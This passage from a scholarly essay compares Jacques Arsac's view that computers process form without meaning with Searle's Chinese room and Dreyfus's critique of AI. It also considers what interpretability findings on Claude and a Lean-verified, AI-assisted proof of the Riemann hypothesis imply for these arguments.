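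That position is milder than "machines do not think" suggests, and it is compatible with part of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. Their claim was about intelligent action, and Arsac could accept it while denying that the action involved ideas. He could not accept the stronger view that *Les leçons de l'intelligence artificielle* describes, in which the human mind is a program for manipulating symbols that have no meaning of their own. On that view, the difference Arsac sees between himself and the machine disappears, because both manipulate such symbols.

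Arsac also cites Thomas Hobbes as a predecessor. In the lecture, he says he had discovered that the seventeenth-century English philosopher wanted people to calculate with words regardless of their meaning, as they do with numbers. But Hobbes thought that reasoning was calculation, which puts him much closer to Simon than to Arsac.

### Representations that no one chose

The programs Arsac, Newell and Simon had in mind used symbols that people had chosen. A clerk decided that 2 stood for "married", and a programmer wrote the rule for flat batteries. Neural networks, which became a serious rival to this approach in the mid-1980s, form their own internal states during training. Designers still choose how to cut text into pieces and number them, but no one decides which internal state corresponds to Texas.

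Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. A model's internal states are long lists of numbers that are hard to read directly, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using components called features, each active on relatively few texts. They labelled a feature by looking at the texts that activated it, and traced how features influenced one another. They then altered features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as they predicted.

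When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". While it produced this answer, features associated with Texas became active, although the word "Texas" wasn't in the question. When the researchers replaced these features with ones associated with California, the answer became "Sacramento". In another test, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active features were specific to each language, but the features for smallness and for opposites were shared. When they replaced the smallness features with features for "hot", the model gave words for "cold".

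Arsac's sundial example had one string with two meanings, whereas here "small" and *petit*, which have nothing in common as strings, lead partly to the same internal state, and that state helps determine the answer. This looks more like the interpreter, who translates through an image, than the Latin pupil, who works from word endings. Arsac could object that the researchers supplied the label "Texas", as the user supplies the meaning of 2, and that the feature itself is only a number. But they couldn't have chosen any label they liked, because calling the feature "California" would have led them to predict the wrong change in the answer.

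The second network only approximates the model, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tests also concern relations among words and facts in text, and the model had no direct experience of Texas. The tests are good evidence against the idea that a program can only follow the surface of its input, but they don't settle whether the internal state means Texas to the model.

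Andler and Khamassi give a reason for caution that would remain even if results of this sort improved. Early AI researchers, they write, set aside everything that seems to require an inner life, including consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions. The researchers meant this to be provisional, but human cognition is very hard to imagine without these things, so setting them aside meant giving up on synthetic intelligence and settling for a substitute. A model that performs better at its tasks may then be a better substitute without being any closer to synthetic intelligence. This warning about what performance can prove is sound, but it isn't evidence that current models lack understanding, which could still arise without researchers aiming for it. Andler and Khamassi also say that intelligence has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to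 be sure either way.

### Finding a proof and checking one

In the 1983 article, Arsac chose a sharper test, the proving of theorems by computer. Programmers give the computer axioms as strings and turn the rules of reasoning into rules for rewriting strings. For example, from "A implies B" and "B implies C" the program may write "A implies C". It tries every rule, then every rule on every result, and must eventually reach any theorem that follows, but the search can take too long. If ten rules apply at each step (the figures here aren't Arsac's), there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them. Arsac concluded that this method could never prove a theorem that wasn't obvious.

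He was "absolutely certain" that mathematicians don't work like this. They follow only a few directions, which they choose in ways nobody can spell out, and people say the successful ones have intuition. According to Farine, the 1987 book also lists intuition among the things that make man more than intelligence.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

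Lean's proof checking is formal processing as Arsac defined it. Lean compares each step with the rules, and the check would still succeed if someone consistently replaced every name in the proof with K1, K2 and so on. Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the end expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Someone has to read the definitions to judge that, which Arsac would class as interpretation.

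A shorter version of the proof appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed it too. Even that version ran to 76,000 lines, far too many to find by trying every sequence of rules. Finding the proof therefore required choosing promising directions, and Alpöge did only part of that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a computer can do a large part of the work for which Arsac thought mathematicians needed intuition, though it doesn't show that Claude would have found the approach alone.

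Arsac had seen how a program might learn to choose among paths. His article describes programs that estimate each path's chance of success. They prove many simple theorems, and each time they raise the estimate for the path that worked and lower it for those that failed. Modern training is far more elaborate, but it also adjusts numbers according to results. He could therefore say that Claude did its share by a formal shortcut and never had a mathematical idea. That is consistent with what he said about chess, but it means that identical proofs could be produced with or without thought. If he said instead that choosing the right idea among so many counts as working with meaning, he would have to accept that a computer can work with meaning.

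## Comparison with Searle and Dreyfus

With the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Arsac is left claiming that a program does much of a mathematician's work but has no mathematical ideas. Searle designed an argument for this kind of case, in which a program performs as well as a person. Dreyfus argued instead that programs would not perform as well, because people rely on skills that nobody can write down as rules.

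### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues against strong AI. He has no objection to "weak AI", which uses programs as tools for testing ideas about the mind. His main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear the story say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories.

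Searle tests whether running a program is enough for understanding by imagining that he does the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows a rulebook in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything the program does, he concludes that running it can't be enough for understanding.

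The example rests on the principle that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle writes that formal symbols have "only a syntax" because by themselves they don't symbolise anything. They lack intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a belief is about something. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understands French better than German), but holds that the computer understands nothing.

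Arsac needed this principle too, but he did not argue for it. Searle describes a case of formal processing in which a person carries out the steps and can say whether he understands. Duchâteau's Portuguese friend, conjugating French verbs from instructions, is in much the same position, but he reveals his lack of understanding by writing *je aime*. Searle's room makes no mistakes, so his argument does not depend on the program performing badly.

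### The replies, and which of them affect Arsac

AI researchers could not agree on what was wrong with Searle's example. The philosopher Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's later book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *London Review of Books*, called their disagreement embarrassing. Their disagreement doesn't show that Searle was right, since an argument can have several faults.

Searle heard the objection at Berkeley that he is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands the stories. He answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. If someone says that a Chinese subsystem inside him understands, he replies that his English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers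 to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules is weaker than it looks. The man's reports in English are a poor guide to everything going on in his head, and if someone asks him in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, he will presumably follow the rules and answer yes. Searle can say that this answer is just more squiggles to the man, but whether anything in him understands it is the point in dispute. Searle accuses his opponents of begging the question, but his own description of the Chinese subsystem is open to the same charge. His stomach example is a better argument, because his opponents must answer it by saying what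 a system needs besides inputs and outputs.

This reply also applies to Arsac's argument, but he could grant part of it. In his scheme, people encode the data and interpret the result, so a computer together with its designers and users does work with meaning. Similarly, an election expresses a political choice even though the people counting the ballots ignore that choice. Searle comes closest to Arsac when he writes that the information in the room is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". But Arsac has to deny that the machine, its program and its data understand anything once the people have gone. The only support for this in the 1995 lecture is the contrast between characters and ideas.

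Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that adding causal connections with the world already concedes that understanding is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know that and goes on matching shapes.

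The robot is a harder case for Arsac than for Searle. When Arsac defends the originality of his thesis in the lecture, he points to its account of how people supply formal data and interpret the result. But nobody encodes what the robot's camera picks up or interprets the output before its arm moves. Arsac could say that the engineers settled the interpretation in advance when they chose the camera and the motors, but then their understanding would have to account for a nail that the robot hammers years later in a house they have never seen. Searle's answer would help Arsac if it works, but Arsac would have to ask what the rule-follower can understand instead of who interprets the output.

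Another suggestion was a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces it with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells). Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation copies the pattern of the signals but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states. He can therefore answer the objection that nerve cells, like computers, respond only to physical signals. Arsac could answer it only with his belief that he did not have the nature of a machine.

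Searle had no such belief. He answers "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because people are machines that think. He considers it an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could think, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. But he doesn't say which causal powers thinking requires, so nobody can examine a computer and find that it lacks them.

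Searle's thesis is about programs, not electronics, so he doesn't object to the idea that engineers might one day build devices with the right causal powers. Arsac isn't arguing about electronics either, and he wanted his thesis to hold even if someone invented an information-processing machine that wasn't a computer.

### Dreyfus on skill and situation

Dreyfus published "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 and *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, with new editions of the book in 1979 and 1992. According to the reference article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he argued in these works that human intelligence depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes, not on manipulating symbols. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how people experience the world.

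*Les leçons de l'intelligence artificielle* describes Dreyfus's five stages of skill. A beginner picks out features that are the same in every context and applies rules to them. A learner driver, for example, thinks about each movement of the foot on the clutch. With experience the learner stops relying on rules, and at the last stage the expert sees the whole situation as like one met before and acts at once. By one estimate, a chess grandmaster can distinguish about 50,000 types of position and respond to them without analysis. Dreyfus also considers everyone an expert at coping with daily life.

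Dreyfus argues that an expert needn't be following rules, even if an observer can use rules to describe the expert's performance. A cyclist, for instance, stays balanced without solving the equations a physicist could write to describe how.

The body matters because much of what people know is how to move and what to expect. *Les leçons* takes an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Learning to feel silk means learning how to move one's hand over the cloth and what to expect from it, rather than comparing sensations with a stored list of properties. Someone who has learned to recognise silk by eye can also recognise it by touch.

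The situation matters because it determines which facts are relevant. A chess player sees a threat against the background of the whole game, and a listener understands a word as part of a sentence and a sentence as part of a conversation. To write this background down, a programmer has to turn it into separate facts, and people must then decide which are relevant. Arsac had noticed something similar in 1983 about the context researchers gave their programs.

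Unlike Dreyfus, Arsac was not generally suspicious of representation. The first step of his scheme is to represent knowledge as a string, and he thought this worked well for a great many tasks. Lucas de Souza's master's thesis, *Intelligence artificielle et philosophie* (1992), discusses Searle's and Dreyfus's critiques of AI together, but Arsac's main argument, about form and meaning, is closer to Searle's, while his appeal to intuition is closer to Dreyfus's.

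The difference is clear in the case of Herbert, a robot that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built to collect empty drinks cans. Herbert had no central program and no internal model of the room. One layer of its control system stopped it near obstacles, and another kept it moving. When it detected a shape like a table, another routine looked for a can, and an arm picked it up. *Les leçons* credits Herbert with a rudimentary but real common sense, because it responds only to what matters for its task. Searle's answer to the robot reply would imply that Herbert understands nothing. Arsac's three steps hardly describe Herbert, because nobody encodes its data or reads its results, although every layer still processes signals without regard to what they mean.

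Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied at length to Dreyfus's early papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He warns against using introspection to settle questions about machines, since nobody has been a computer and can compare that with being human. The warning applies at least as well to Arsac, whose evidence that he reflects on ideas is that he finds himself doing so. Twelve years later, Searle tried to avoid this problem by imagining himself in the computer's place. But he can report only what the person following the rules would notice, which is why critics keep raising the systems reply.

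### Forecasts, and claims that no performance can refute

Dreyfus's argument led to forecasts that programs would fail at certain tasks, and for a long time these forecasts seemed accurate. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, found three essential faults in Dreyfus's book but still accepted its arguments and predictions. Progress in computer chess was already undermining those predictions. Early programmers asked strong players to explain their play and wrote the advice into programs as rules of thumb, with mediocre results. Much faster computers overcame this weakness, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

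Language models are a more serious test, because people don't write their knowledge into them as rules. They learn from an enormous number of examples, which is closer to how Dreyfus's expert works than his beginner. Their success supports his view that written rules were the wrong way to capture such skills, but it counts against the broader claim in his title, since a trained model is still a computer carrying out formal operations. It also counts against the idea that competence with language requires a body. Collins's title suggests instead that machines lack a place in a society, though a model trained on a society's writing has at least been exposed to that society.

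Better programs don't weaken Searle's argument, because he grants perfect performance from the start. For the same reason, he can't use a computer's errors as evidence that it lacks understanding. His only support is the thought experiment and the principle he draws from it.

Arsac makes claims about what machines can do and about whether they have ideas, and he doesn't always keep the two apart. He thought that a spelling checker couldn't correct *mâle* to *mal* and that formal search would never prove a theorem that wasn't obvious. Present systems have shown that he was wrong about both. His claim that a machine processes characters and has no ideas is like Searle's. The spelling checker example makes this claim look better supported than it is. It isn't evidence for the claim, because on Arsac's view a checker that corrected *mâle* every time would still be processing characters.

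### Anticipation or parallel

Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965) came first. Arsac says he worked out what information was while on holiday in 1969, and Dunod published his *La science informatique* the following year. Searle's paper appeared in 1980, and "Les machines à penser" came after all of these.

Arsac may therefore have anticipated Searle, but the case rests largely on his memory. In the lecture he says that he began the book in the last months of 1968 and that the question of information came up again while he was writing it. The publication date fits this account but doesn't prove that the book contains the idea of information as a container. Maître Bafouillet complains that Arsac presented his thesis more than 25 years earlier, which also points to about 1970, but Arsac wrote the lawyer's lines. The 1988 Grenoble paper is also a recollection. Since Arsac had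 forgotten a 1965 meeting at which he took the minutes, 1969 is best treated as approximate.

Even if the date is right, it is the date of the definition of information, not of the argument against thinking machines. One can hold both that computers process form and that they think, as Newell and Simon did. The earliest text found in which Arsac argues that machines don't think is his 1983 *Communio* article, published three years after Searle's paper. He may have reached the conclusion much earlier, since he disliked the name "electronic brain" from the start, but no dated text shows it.

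Arsac knew Dreyfus's work before 1987. Flammarion's French translation of *What Computers Can't Do*, *Intelligence artificielle : mythes et limites* (1984), includes commentaries by Arsac, Mario Borillo and Jacques Pitrat. This doesn't show that Arsac agreed with Dreyfus, and his three-step scheme was in print a year before the translation. Dreyfus could have encouraged him to stress intuition in the 1987 book, but Arsac had already contrasted mathematicians' intuition with formal search in 1983. The lecture mentions Philippe Dreyfus but not Hubert.

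There is no comparable evidence for Searle. Arsac could have read him in French, since Hermann published a translation of Searle's 1984 BBC lectures as *Du cerveau au savoir* in 1985. Searle's 1980 paper came out in French in a translated anthology in 1987, probably too late to affect Arsac's book, which was published the same year. The lecture doesn't mention Searle either. The similarity between the two men's arguments doesn't prove that one learned from the other, since both started from a fact about computers that was already well known.

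### Hobbes and Peter Lucas

Arsac names two forerunners of his own. The first is Hobbes, whom he discovered only after believing for some time that formal processing was a very new idea. Hobbes is an odd ally for a critic of thinking machines. The philosopher Daniel Andler, who wrote a preface to the French translation of Dreyfus, writes in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (2023) that the key ideas of AI were already present in embryo in Hobbes and Leibniz, and in logicians from Aristotle to Frege.

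The other forerunner is Peter Lucas. Bafouillet says in the lecture that he could accuse Arsac of plagiarism, because Lucas had shown in his 1962 thesis that a computer belongs to the family of Turing machines, Alan Turing's abstract model of calculation by fixed rules. According to Bafouillet, it followed that a computer can do only formal processing and is no help with undecidable properties, those for which no program can give the right answer in every case.

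The standard example is determining whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

Arsac accepts that Lucas came first on formal processing, but replies that Lucas discussed only computers and left out the encoding and interpretation of data and the formal processing that people did before computers, such as counting votes. The lecture is the only evidence found for the thesis, so Lucas's priority depends on Arsac's description of it. If the description is accurate, Lucas had stated the premise that computers process only form seven years before Arsac's holiday and eighteen before Searle's paper. But undecidability limits what programs can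 work out, and it doesn't show that a program within that limit isn't thinking.

### Readers of "Les machines à penser"

By about 1990, writers on medical informatics and on the social effects of computing were listing Arsac's book in their bibliographies. In the medical literature it appeared beside Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, and *Mind over Machine*, which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart. These writers evidently placed Arsac among the critics of AI, though a bibliography doesn't show what they thought of his argument.

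Farine is the only writer found who discusses *Les machines à penser*. He gives Arsac his own section, headed "La notion de sens" ("The notion of meaning"), and his references include Dreyfus but not Searle. In this 1992 French-language survey, Arsac therefore takes the place that an English-speaking writer would probably have given to the Chinese room. Farine also quotes Winograd and Flores as saying that nobody can build a machine that exhibits or successfully models intelligent behaviour. That claim is much stronger than the one he reports from Arsac, who rejects the phrase "thinking machines" but sets no limit on how intelligently a machine might behave.
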